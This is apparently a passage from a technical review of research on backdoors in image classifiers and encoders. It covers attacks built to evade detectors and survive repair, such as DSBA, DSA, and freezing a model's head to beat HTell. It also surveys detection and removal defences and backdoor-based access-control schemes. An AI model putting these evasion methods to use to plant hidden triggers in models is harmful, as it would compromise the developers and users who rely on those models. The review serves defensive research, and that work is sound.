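*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the similarly named DSA, is an attack on *self-supervised* models, which learn from unlabelled images. This training produces an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and customers add their own small classifier. The attacker supplies the encoder and controls its training, but does not know what customers will use it for.

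A generator computes a faint trigger for each image, and the attacker trains it in alternation with the encoder. One loss term moves a marked image's features towards those of the target class and keeps clean images' features close to what an untampered encoder would produce. Another directly penalises differences between the features of clean and marked images:

L_dist = λ₁·D(P_clean, P_marked) + λ₂·(‖μ_clean − μ_marked‖² + ‖σ_clean − σ_marked‖²)

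Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ; μ and σ are the features' means and spreads; and the λs are weights. Other terms limit the trigger's size and penalise frequency content and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which should also make frequency analysis harder.

The attack succeeded 99.67% of the time when Wang and colleagues trained the encoder on STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs, and the final classifier on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 84.15%, slightly above the 83.22% with an untampered encoder. The success rate stayed above 93% across nine pairs of datasets.

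Beatrix's accuracy on the STL-10 test was 48.45%, compared with about 97% against an earlier encoder attack that used a fixed patch. It caught 4 of 497 marked images, less than 1%, and wrongly flagged 22 of 502 clean ones. Its accuracy was near 50% only because about half of the images were clean, so Wang and colleagues understate the failure when they describe the result as close to random guessing.

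The distribution loss is the obvious explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. Removing it left the attack success rate almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues do not report how Beatrix performed without it. Still, DSBA evaded Beatrix without the drop in clean accuracy seen in Ma and colleagues' own adaptive attack. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor, twice as long as for the earlier encoder attack.

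### Probing a model with random features

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, May 2026) introduced HTell, a detector that needs no images. HTell works on the *head*, the last part of a classifier, which turns internal features into class probabilities. Training a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. HTell therefore feeds the head random numbers in place of features and averages the probability of each class. If one class receives far more than its share, HTell reports a backdoor targeting that class.

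To check a model, the defender needs only its architecture and the ability to run its parts separately. Setting the thresholds takes more preparation. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and a new architecture would need its own calibration set.

In the main test, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The attacks in the study include ISSBA, Input-Aware, LIRA and WaNet, but Yu and colleagues pool the results, so there is no separate figure for sample-specific triggers. Based on the model counts, each of ten attacks appears to have contributed about 480 models, and HTell missed 47 models in total. Even if all 47 belonged to a single attack such as ISSBA, HTell would have caught about 90% of that attack's models.

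HTell also detected classifiers built on encoders with DRUPE, another backdoor that makes the internal features of marked and clean images similar. This suggests that HTell might also work in cases like DSBA, where Beatrix fails, but Yu and colleagues did not test DSBA.

An attacker who knows about HTell can train a clean model, freeze its head and plant the backdoor only in the earlier layers. This cut the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Yu and colleagues moved the random probes one block earlier, detection recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. The attacker could presumably freeze that block too, but would then have fewer layers in which to hide the backdoor.

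## Removing the backdoor from a trained model (2021–2026)

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to remove the backdoor and keep the rest. Most repair methods need the model's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, typically 1–5% of the size of the training set. They don't need the trigger, so a trigger that varies between images gains less from doing so than it does against a detector. A good repair brings the attack success rate close to zero and costs no more than a point or two of clean accuracy. (Someone who steals a model that works only on triggered inputs can try the same methods to unlock it.)

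### Why ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable

Fine-tuning on clean images corrects only the model's errors on those images, and a backdoored model makes few. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of the training images, all clean. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed, and the neurons most involved in the backdoor received no larger updates than the others. Fine-tuning cut WaNet's success rate to 1.3%, but left ISSBA's at 90.0% and Input-Aware's at 65.9%.

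Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the poisoning rate. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning removed BadNets, Blended and ISSBA from CIFAR-10 models when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data, but mostly failed at 5% or less. They plotted the internal features of a Blended model to see why. At 10%, the marked images formed a cluster separate from the real members of the target class, so retraining the final layer was enough to give the cluster different labels. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. Poisoning fewer images leaves fewer false labels to notice and may also make the backdoor harder to remove.

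This can't be the whole explanation, because the Blended backdoor that survived in the first study also had a poisoning rate of 10%. The two studies used different variants of ResNet-18 and different tuning settings.

### Moving the final layer away from its old weights

Min and colleagues' own method, *feature shift tuning* (FST), forces a larger change. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. FST replaces these weights with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean images to minimise

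L(clean images) + α·⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here L is the usual loss, w₀ is the original set of final-layer weights, w is the new set, and α sets the strength of the second term. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two sets point in the same direction. If the original weights were (3, 4), keeping them would give an inner product of 25, changing them to (4, −3) would give 0, and reversing them would give −25. All three sets have length 5. Without the fixed length, training could lower the second term without limit by making the weights bigger.

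The defender can't observe the backdoor's features without a trigger, so FST uses the original final layer as a stand-in for them. Once the final layer's weights change direction, the earlier layers must change too, or the model would mislabel clean images. Training on clean data does nothing to keep images with the trigger in the target class.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FST cut ISSBA's success rate from 97.4% to 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. FST made ten passes over 2% of the training data. Randomly reinitializing the final layer but omitting the inner-product term left ISSBA's success rate at 43.7%.

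### Disturbing large weights

Zhu and colleagues use a different signal. They observed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights, which may be how a trigger's features override everything else in the picture. Their method, FT-SAM, adapts *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even when someone disturbs them slightly:

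minimise over w: max L(w + ε), with ‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ c

At each step, the program finds the disturbance ε to the weights that most increases the loss on clean images, computes the gradient at the disturbed weights, and uses it to update the original ones. The limit c applies to ε after each entry is divided by the size of its weight, so large weights can move further. If c is 0.1, a weight of 2 can move by up to 0.2, but a weight of 0.1 by only 0.01. The most suspect neurons therefore change most. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the success rate of ISSBA from 97.1% to 2.8% and that of Input-Aware from 98.4% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point for both.

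### Unlearning and recovery

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for neurons to delete, but don't assume that these are idle on clean images. Their method, RNP, has three steps:

1. Train the model to *increase* its loss on clean images until it does no better than guessing. This destroys mainly what it knows about clean images. The backdoor largely survives, and the damaged model tends to assign every image to the target class, which reveals that class to the defender.
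2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter (the group of weights that produces one channel) a multiplier between 0 and 1. Train only the multipliers to recover accuracy on the same clean images.
3. Go back to the original model and delete the filters whose multipliers fell close to 0.

The defender looks for the backdoor in the filters that must be turned down for the model to work again on clean images. The second step must be coarser than the first. If every weight could change, training would restore the clean functions and the defender would learn nothing about the backdoor.

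With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP cut the attack success rate of Input-Aware from nearly 100% to 15.2% and that of LIRA from 100% to 13.5%. It deleted 59 neurons for Input-Aware and 112 for LIRA, compared with 41 for BadNets, so these complicated triggers involved more neurons than a simple patch, but still few enough to remove.

RNP is less precise when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data or less, and it can perform worse with more clean data. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, clean accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks, including Input-Aware. The suggested reason is that triggers covering the whole image may resemble clean features, so using more clean data for unlearning makes RNP more likely to delete useful neurons by accident.

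### Why ISSBA survived pruning but not tuning

In the 2021 tests, ISSBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time after heavy pruning. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues found in their work on DSA that, at a poisoning rate of 5%, FST cut ISSBA's success rate from 98.1% to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 1.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

Both results can hold because pruning deletes neurons that are idle on clean images, whereas tuning updates neurons that clean images use. Li and colleagues, who designed ISSBA, conjectured that its trigger shares neurons with clean images. If they are right, this overlap protects the backdoor from pruning but exposes it to tuning.

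The Input-Aware attack fits this explanation. It resisted pruning alone in 2020, but its success rate fell to 11.0% when Zhu and colleagues followed pruning with fine-tuning. The evidence is indirect because the later studies did not repair the 2021 models, which classified larger photographs.

The choice of repair method matters a great deal, and so do its settings. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) and the study by Zhu and colleagues both started from ISSBA models with a clean accuracy of 92.88%, yet got very different success rates after the same repairs:

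| Repair | Zhu and colleagues | *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 20.3% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 16.2% | 60.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 97.1% | 0.6% |

Adversarial neuron pruning deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. The two studies' results differ most for Neural Cleanse. In the first, the repaired model's accuracy and attack success rate were unchanged, presumably because Neural Cleanse had flagged nothing. In the second, Neural Cleanse removed a backdoor that it is supposed to miss. A single figure for ISSBA's resistance to a defence is therefore weak evidence, whether it favours the attack or the defence. FST's results are more consistent, since Wang and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-10 is close to the one Min and colleagues reported three years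 earlier.

### Searching for the trigger's effect inside the network

A more recent repair method takes the idea behind Neural Cleanse and applies it to features instead of pixels. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for a single change to the features just before the final layer that would send every clean image to class k. They choose the smallest such change, s:

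minimise ½‖s‖², with (w_k − w_j)·(s + φ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every image xᵢ and every other class j

Here φ(xᵢ) is the image's features, and w_k and w_j are the final-layer weights for the two classes. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class. If class k trails another class by 6 points on the worst-placed image, s has to make up all 6. Training a backdoor tends to bring the target class closer to clean images, so that class should need an unusually small change.

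For an Input-Aware model on CIFAR-10, the change for the target class was the smallest, at 2.92 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the next smallest was 0.15 below. Although the triggers differ in their pixels, a single change to the features was enough to identify their target. The defender then tunes the model so that clean images keep their correct labels even with this change, s, added to their features.

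This cut Input-Aware to 0.4% and LIRA to 0.1% on CIFAR-10, and both to 0% on traffic signs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1.5 points. In the same tests, FST cut Input-Aware to 1.0% but left LIRA at 19.9% and the fixed BadNets patch at 100%. So a sample-specific trigger is not necessarily harder to remove than a fixed one, and FST is less dependable than its results on ISSBA suggest. The new method assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test it on ISSBA.

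All these success rates are for the attacker's own triggers, and other triggers may still work after a repair. Abad and colleagues did not fully remove an Input-Aware backdoor even when they tuned the model with the original trigger and correct labels.

### Putting triggers where clean images are rare

Wang and colleagues designed DSA to survive repair. In a region where clean images never belong to the target class, their formula for that class's probability, given earlier, simplifies to

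ρ / ((1 − ρ)·r + ρ)

Here ρ is the poisoning rate and r is the density of clean images divided by that of marked ones. If ρ is 1%, the probability is 1% where the two are equally dense (r = 1), but about 91% where marked images are a thousand times as dense (r = 0.001). Such a region suits the attacker because a few poisoned images are enough to determine the label there, and few clean images fall there to be misclassified. Wang and colleagues add that tuning on the defender's clean images does little to correct the region's labels, because those images come from the same distribution as the clean training images and therefore rarely fall there.

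The formula alone can't explain this resistance. Clean photographs almost never have a BadNets square in the corner, so r is tiny for BadNets too, yet FST removed the BadNets backdoor in these tests. Repair must depend on how rare clean images are in the network's internal representation, as Wang and colleagues also say, and the formula does not measure that directly.

DSA was much harder to remove than ISSBA in most cases. The table gives attack success rates after repair at a poisoning rate of 5%. Before repair, both attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on every dataset.

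| Dataset | ISSBA, FE-tuning | DSA, FE-tuning | ISSBA, FST | DSA, FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 75.1% | 0.1% | 87.8% |
| GTSRB | 90.1% | 74.8% | 0.1% | 52.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.2% | 60.3% | 1.4% | 55.8% |

FE-tuning, a simpler method from Min and colleagues, fixes a random final layer and trains only the earlier ones. On traffic signs, ISSBA resisted it better than DSA did, so a backdoor can survive tuning without placing its triggers in sparse regions. Wang and colleagues say that DSA's success rate after FST was 50 to 85 points above that of the best competing attack, but in their main results the lead ranges from about 30 points on Tiny ImageNet to nearly 100 on MNIST. They did not test DSA against FT-SAM or the method by Iwahana and colleagues.

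Pruning was even less effective. RNP found almost no neurons to delete and left the attack's success rate at 100%, although it neutralised all the other attacks in the comparison. Fine-Pruning failed until it had removed nearly all 512 filters in the layer, and by then clean accuracy had also collapsed.

DSA's resistance to repair depends on the *surrogate*, the clean classifier that the attacker trains to design the triggers. Wang and colleagues tried five surrogates on CIFAR-10, with 262,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Before repair, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with all of them. After FST, the rate was 87.1% with the largest surrogate and 43.9% with the smallest. Needing a larger surrogate is only a modest obstacle for an attacker with enough data, since even the largest of the five is small by current standards.

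### Cleaning the input instead of the model

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to destroy the trigger in each incoming image. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. The method adds noise to the image to break up the trigger, then uses the diffusion model to restore a clean picture. The defender needs no access to the classifier's weights, and a poisoned classifier can process the restored image safely if the trigger is gone. However, strong noise also destroys the picture's content, as *SampDetox* acknowledges.

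In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SampDetox cut DSA's success rate to 17.0% and ISSBA's to 1.5%, with clean accuracies of 90.3% and 89.1%. DSA changes each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels, so fairly mild noise may disrupt it, no matter how sparse the region where the marked image lies. It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues used SampDetox to clean incoming images, as its designers intended, because they describe it as a filter for training data.

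*Lite-BD* (2026) criticises existing input-cleaning methods for working only on triggers confined to one part of the image. The ISSBA result suggests that this criticism does not apply to SampDetox, because ISSBA's trigger covers the whole image.

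## Triggers as access keys that identify the user (2020–2024)

A model owner can reverse the usual backdoor by training a model to fail unless a trigger appears, so that the trigger acts as a key. If each customer's key also hides a different string, the owner can tell whose key marked a given image.

Most protection for trained models helps only after a theft. In *ownership verification*, the owner hides a *watermark* in the model, such as a secret backdoor, and later tests a suspect model for it. A match may help in court, but the thief can use the model until then. *Authorisation control* is meant to make a stolen copy useless from the start. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, survey 17 such schemes. Nine only separate authorised users from everyone else, and the other eight also tell authorised users apart. At least four of those eight come from Xue's group,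 including the one that uses sample-specific triggers.

### Schemes that check the user once

According to the survey, Chen and Wu proposed an early lock in which authorised users run their images through a module that adds an adversarial perturbation. The model is accurate only on the perturbed images. The lock controls access but does not distinguish between users.

*Active DNN IP protection* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives each user a different combination of triggers as a fingerprint. The owner plants N small backdoors in the model. Each user receives a few images that carry some of the N triggers, which the model recognises with moderate confidence. Only the owner has all N triggers in a form the model recognises with high confidence, and this serves as proof of ownership. On three datasets of small images, the model recognised up to 100% of genuine user fingerprints and no forged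 ones, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.61 percentage points.

The number of combinations limits the number of users. A later paper puts this scheme's capacity at 252, the number of ways to choose five triggers from ten. Combinations also overlap. If Alice, who has triggers 1 to 5, and Bob, who has 4 to 8, manage to extract and pool their triggers, they can assemble 56 combinations, 54 of which belong to other people.

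*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial examples as fingerprints. A normal classifier is usually confident about a clean image, so an image that it assigns to a class with 30% confidence is unusual. ActiveGuard creates such images by changing a picture as little as possible so that the model assigns it to a chosen class with confidence close to a chosen value. One user's fingerprint might be "truck, 30%" and another's "truck, 40%".

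An extra layer at the end of the model checks the confidence. If it is within 0.01 of an allowed value, the program reloads the model without the extra layer, and the user can work normally. Otherwise the layer returns random labels. Authorised users got 99.15% accuracy on MNIST and 91.46% on CIFAR-10, while everyone else got 8.92% and 10%. Xue and colleagues combined ten classes with three confidence values to create fingerprints for 30 users, and made 100 test images for each user. The authentication rate was 96–100% on MNIST and 99–100% on CIFAR-10. Of 10,000 forged fingerprints, between 0.01% and 0.1% passed.

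With K classes, a confidence range from z₁ to z₂ and a tolerance of ε, the maximum number of users is

K·(z₂ − z₁) / 2ε

For ten classes, a range of 0.10 to 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.01, this gives 10 × 0.40 / 0.02 = 200 users. But at 200 users, the allowed bands cover the entire range, so any picture that the model classifies with less than 50% confidence, perhaps a blurred photograph, would pass as some user's fingerprint. The tests with 30 users left most of the range empty, so they provide little evidence about security at full capacity.

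ActiveGuard identifies a user at log-in. The images the user submits afterwards are ordinary and contain nothing that identifies the user. The survey describes another scheme from the same group that uses steganography to hide the user's fingerprint in a key image, but the user also submits that image only to prove their identity.

### Wrong labels for clean images

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Specific Backdoor based Active Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Neural Networks*, moved the key into every query. They used the kind of trigger that Li and colleagues had introduced in ISSBA and reversed the labels. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SSAT*, extended the scheme and reported how well it identifies users. It works as follows:

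1. The owner trains a U-Net encoder to hide a string in an image so that the string can later be read back, much as in ISSBA.
2. The owner trains the classifier on clean images with wrong labels and marked images with correct ones. A clean goldfish might have the label "bullfrog", while a marked goldfish keeps the label "goldfish".
3. Each authorised user receives a copy of the encoder that embeds that user's own string.
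4. The user runs every picture through this encoder and submits the result. The classifier recognises the mark and gives the right answer.
5. The owner extracts the string from the submitted picture and looks up the user.

The presence of a single mark therefore unlocks the classifier, and the mark's content identifies the user. The scheme requires no change to the classifier's architecture and works when users can only send queries and receive answers.

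*SSAT* reports in its abstract that the protected model was 97.67% accurate for authorised users and 1.00% accurate for others. The owner identified the right user in 100% of cases, both on ImageNet photographs and on YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of faces taken from videos. The abstract gives only one pair of accuracies for the two datasets and does not state the number of users or the length of the string. Both numbers matter for interpreting the 100%, because identification is much easier with five users than with five thousand.

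The survey adds that JPEG compression hardly changed accuracy for authorised users and that the owner could still read the fingerprint afterwards. It gives no figures for either result or for the compression strength. The assessment is also not independent, since Xue led both the survey and SSAT.

### ActiveDaemon's tokens

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a very similar scheme in much more detail in *ActiveDaemon*. Their encoder is also a U-Net that hides a string in each picture, and they call the resulting change a *token*. The string has 127 bits, of which 64 hold the message (enough for eight characters) and 63 are for an error-correcting code that can repair up to 10 wrong bits.

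About a fifth of the classifier's training images carry tokens and correct labels. The rest have no token and mostly wrong labels. The owner can add ordinary noise to some of the unmarked images so that the classifier learns to ignore disturbances that are not tokens. The marked images contain many random strings, so the classifier learns to accept any string. New customers can therefore start work without retraining, but the classifier contains no record of who is registered. A separate decoder reads the string, and a database records whether that user still has permission. If someone runs the classifier privately, without the decoder and the database, a dismissed customer's token still works.

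The table shows the classifier's accuracy under different conditions. For ImageNet without a token, Ren and colleagues report different values in different tests.

| Dataset | Unprotected model | With token | Without token | With another image's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 92.36% | 11.30% | 12.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.79% | 72.91% | 2.33% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, 400 classes | 76.73% | 75.39% | 0.24–1.91% | 0.27% |
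| Traffic signs | 98.67% | 96.04% | 2.89% | – |

Customers lose 0.9 to 2.6 points of accuracy. A token copied from another picture does almost nothing to restore the correct answer, a much better result than ISSBA's. Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference. The noisy training images may contribute, because they train the classifier to accept a narrower range of tokens. The measures also differ, since a borrowed token has to restore the correct answer among up to 400 classes, while a borrowed ISSBA trigger only has to produce the one target class. Ren and colleagues did not test faces, where ISSBA's triggers were least exclusive. According to the survey, borrowed triggers also failed against the scheme by Wu and colleagues, but it again gives no figures.

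The tokens also work poorly when incomplete. When Ren and colleagues removed a random 40% of a token's pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 24%. Editing a customer's picture could therefore disable its token too. The marked ImageNet pictures have a PSNR of 27.1 dB, almost the same as ISSBA's.

To test identification, Ren and colleagues encoded 18 different strings. Authorised accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points for every string, and the decoder read 98.5–99.9% of the bits correctly. They calculate that eight characters chosen from 26 letters and ten digits could give unique names to 36⁸ users, or about 2.8 trillion, though they tested only the 18 strings.

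At ActiveDaemon's bit accuracy of 98.5%, only 38% of 64-bit messages (0.985⁶⁴) would arrive without a mistake if errors were independent. The error-correcting code makes up for this by correcting up to 10 errors in 127 bits. Under the same assumption, more than 10 errors would occur only about four times in a million. Real errors probably cluster in pictures that are difficult to mark, so failures would be more common than that. ActiveDaemon's figure can't be compared with SSAT's 100%, because SSAT's figure counts whole fingerprints rather than bits.

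Running the encoder on a 400 × 400 pixel picture takes about 10.3 billion operations, nearly as many as the large classifier ResNet-152 needs for one prediction. Customers with weak devices could instead upload the unmarked picture with the encoder's weights, which serve as part of their credentials, and let the server add the token.

### Which wrong answers to train

An unauthorised user should learn nothing about the correct label, and low accuracy alone does not ensure this. If the owner trains the model to label every clean picture as the class after the correct one in the list, its accuracy is close to zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can move each label back by one and use the model.

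*Mutual information* measures this kind of leak:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

Y is the correct label and Ŷ is the model's answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the answer, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A model that always answers with the class after the correct one leaves no uncertainty, so it leaks all 3.32 bits, as much as a perfect classifier. A model that answers "aeroplane" to everything leaks no information about the label, even though it is right 10% of the time.

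Ren and colleagues compared two ways of assigning wrong labels during training on CIFAR-10. Shifting each label by one gave unauthorised users an accuracy of 2.4%, and using a single wrong class for everything gave them 11.3%. The single class is safer despite the higher accuracy, and they recommend using either that or random labels.

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reversed training, but ties the model to a device by computing the trigger from tiny manufacturing differences in the authorised user's chip. Each clean image gets a random label from among the *incorrect* classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.13% with the trigger and 6.02% without it, which is worse than guessing. A model that learned this training data perfectly would give the correct class the lowest probability, so an attacker who can see the probabilities could identify it by choosing the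 least likely class. Drawing the random labels from all ten classes would prevent this. In practice, the model may reveal little about the correct class. Yang and colleagues estimate that the network's features for clean images contained only about 0.1 bits of information about the label, though their plot of those features still shows faint groupings by class.

According to the abstracts of both papers on the sample-specific scheme, clean images get wrong labels, but neither abstract covers how the owner chooses those labels. Whether SSAT's 1.00% is suspiciously low depends on that choice and on the number of classes. With 100 classes, random guessing would also give 1.00%.

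### What a decoded name proves

A decoder always outputs some string, even for a picture that nobody has marked. The owner therefore needs a rule for deciding when the string is close enough to a customer's. As an illustration (these are not SSAT's settings), suppose each customer has 100 independent random bits, and the owner accepts a match if at least 90 agree. An unrelated string agrees with any given bit half the time, so it passes with probability

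2⁻¹⁰⁰ · Σₖ C(100, k) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, with k running from 90 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits agree. Even if the owner compares the string with those of a million customers, the chance of a false match is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The calculation depends on the bits being random, but the bits that encode names are not. In the usual eight-bit code for text, every lower-case letter starts with the same three bits, so any two eight-letter lower-case names agree on at least 24 of their 64 bits. An error-correcting code like ActiveDaemon's makes the strings for even similar names differ substantially. Because it can correct 10 errors, any two valid strings must differ in at least 21 of their 127 bits. Assigning random serial numbers to customers would also solve the problem.

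Missed matches are far more likely than chance matches. If the decoder gets each bit wrong 5% of the time, about 1% of genuine queries fall below the same threshold of 90 matches. If heavy compression raises the error rate to 10%, about 42% do. The owner could lower the threshold considerably before accidental matches became a concern, since even at 80 matches out of 100, an unrelated string has only about a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of passing.

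Stolen and shared encoders are a more serious problem, because they produce a correct match for the wrong person. If Bob runs a picture through Alice's encoder, the decoder outputs Alice's string with no errors. The string is evidence of which encoder marked the picture, but not of whether Alice ran it, lent it to Bob or had it stolen. The owner, who made the encoder, could also mark a picture in Alice's name, which weakens the string as evidence if she disputes the charge.

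ActiveDaemon makes impersonation easier in one respect, because all customers can use the same encoder, which takes the identity string as an input. Someone who has the encoder and learns Alice's string can enter it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the string could contain a cloud account or an access key, and they leave the threat from former staff and dishonest customers to future work. An account name is a poor choice because other people may know it. SSAT gives each customer an encoder with the string already set, and the survey argues that customers cannot access the fingerprint. That depends on how the owner builds the string in. If it is a fixed input stored next to the network's weights, a customer who can open the file could replace the string.

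To identify the user, the owner also needs access to the submitted picture. The decoder can check every query if the model runs on the owner's server. On a customer's device or a thief's computer, the lock may still work, but nobody reads the identifying strings. This limits how much the fingerprint adds to ordinary security, because a server that receives pictures usually knows which account sent them. Ren and colleagues present their tokens as a second check for cases where an attacker gets past the log-in. A mark inside the picture could also help if pictures reach the server through a reseller, or if investigators recover saved inputs from a device that ran a stolen copy.

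### Signatures and derived keys

Later designs use standard cryptography to identify users. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attach a program that checks *digital signatures* to an ordinary classifier. A private key creates signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. In their access protocol, each user has a private key. A query with a valid signature gets the classifier's answer, and any other query gets an output from the checking program.

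This addresses the dispute between Alice and the owner, as long as Alice generates her private key herself and the owner never has it. The owner then cannot forge her signature, so a valid one shows that someone used her key, though that could be Bob if she lent it to him.

Ngo and colleagues also propose a protocol for identifying who leaked access. The owner signs a message and prepares a separate set of test inputs for each user. The model does well on Bob's test set only when it receives Bob's signature. If Bob passes his signature to Carol, the owner can trace the leak by checking whose test set works with Carol's access. The owner creates the signatures, so the protocol does not protect Bob from a dishonest owner. The security proofs cover an adversary who can only query the model, but someone with the model's files could try to detach the classifier from the checking program.

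*CHIP* (2025) ties access to a *passport*, a secret input that the model needs to work properly. *CHIP* uses a chameleon hash, a function that turns data into a short code. Only someone with a secret key, called a trapdoor, can find different data that give the same code. The owner, who holds this key, can issue many passports and user licences that match one fixed owner signature, but users can't create new ones. A licence can therefore identify the customer who received it.

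*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) derives each user's key from a master key and the user's identifier with HMAC-SHA256, a standard cryptographic function. Knowing some users' keys does not reveal the master key or anyone else's key. The owner sends each user a key and a separate credential file, which is bound to the user, the model and its version. To add a user, the owner computes a new key and issues a new file without changing the model. ActiveDaemon can also add users without retraining, but its security against impersonation depends on a learned encoder, and Ren and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee for it.

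Making the credentials more secure does not strengthen the lock trained into the classifier. *IDEA* (2024), another protection scheme for multiple users, criticises several previous locks for changing mainly the last one or two layers. The earlier layers then compute almost the same features for authorised and unauthorised images, so a thief who fine-tunes the model already has most of the features an accurate classifier needs.

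## Can someone without the key unlock the model? (2022–2026)

How hard it is to unlock a protected classifier depends on what the thief has. Some thieves can only send pictures and read the answers. Others have one customer's marked picture, the model's weights, or an encoder that makes the marks. Most published tests cover outsiders, and very few cover dishonest customers.

### Queries alone

According to *IDEA*, SSAT gives each clean picture the label of the next class in the list, and a thief can undo this shift. *IDEA* rebuilt SSAT this way and measured an accuracy of 93.53% on CIFAR-10 with the mark and 0.60% without it. The paper doesn't report the accuracy after shifting the answers back by one, but that accuracy would be above 90% if the model learned the shifted labels about as well as the true ones.

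ActiveDaemon closes this gap by using a single wrong class. Ren and colleagues tested the model with random noise in place of a token, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.73%. They also tried *model extraction*, in which a thief collects the victim model's answers to unlabelled pictures and trains a substitute on them. When the thief had no tokens, the substitute was 9.74% accurate for a protected CIFAR-10 model, compared with 89.16% for an unprotected one.

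With the signature check by Ngo and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.26% with a valid key and 9.91% without one. On ImageNet, it was 80.11% and 0.09%. When the check fails, the program swaps the scores of the classifier's top class and a class chosen by a keyed hash of the picture. This is safe if users see only the final label, but not if they see every class's score. A tiny change to the picture makes the hash choose a different class, and the right answer is then usually the class whose score changes but is never the highest. The security proofs concern forged signatures and don't rule out this leak.

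### One marked picture and its original

The survey by Xue and colleagues describes a forgery test on the 2022 scheme by Wu and colleagues. The attacker knows that the lock is a backdoor, has obtained a marked picture and its original by chance, and adds the difference between them to another clean picture. The survey reports that the model's accuracy on these forgeries stayed fairly low, but gives no figures.

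The explanation offered is that the encoder makes a different trigger for each picture and that each trigger works only on its own picture. The second claim does not follow from the first. Li and colleagues found that ISSBA triggers borrowed from other pictures worked 98.1% of the time on faces.

Wu and colleagues used a face dataset, YouTube Aligned Face, alongside ImageNet, but the survey does not report the forgery test separately for faces. The explanation may not hold for them, because the faces are aligned, as ISSBA's were, and neighbouring video frames can be almost identical, so a trigger made for one frame may well fit the next. The published descriptions also do not mention training against borrowed triggers, such as Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger mode. However, a forgery must restore the correct name, which is harder than producing ISSBA's one fixed target.

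Three of the survey's four authors also worked on the 2022 scheme, so its conclusion is not independent. ActiveDaemon's result with borrowed tokens is better evidence, though it covers only objects. *IDEA* says that a trigger cannot be copied to another picture but reports no test of this.

A signature can be easier to reuse than a sample-specific trigger. In Ngo and colleagues' protocol, the signature covers only the first picture in a batch. If the signature were sent with the query, an eavesdropper could put that signed picture in front of a new batch. Including a fresh serial number in the signed message would prevent this. As described, however, the protocol has the user give the private key to the system, which then makes the signature, so anyone who could read the full query would have the key.

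### The model's weights

Someone who stole the model files could delete Ngo and colleagues' signature check. A trained lock has no separate part to delete, but the thief can search for a trigger that opens it. Ren and colleagues tried this on ActiveDaemon, assuming that the attacker also had the original training data. Their best attack reached 47.66% accuracy on ImageNet. They count this as a success for the lock, which is generous because customers with valid tokens got only 75.39% and users without tokens got less than 2%.

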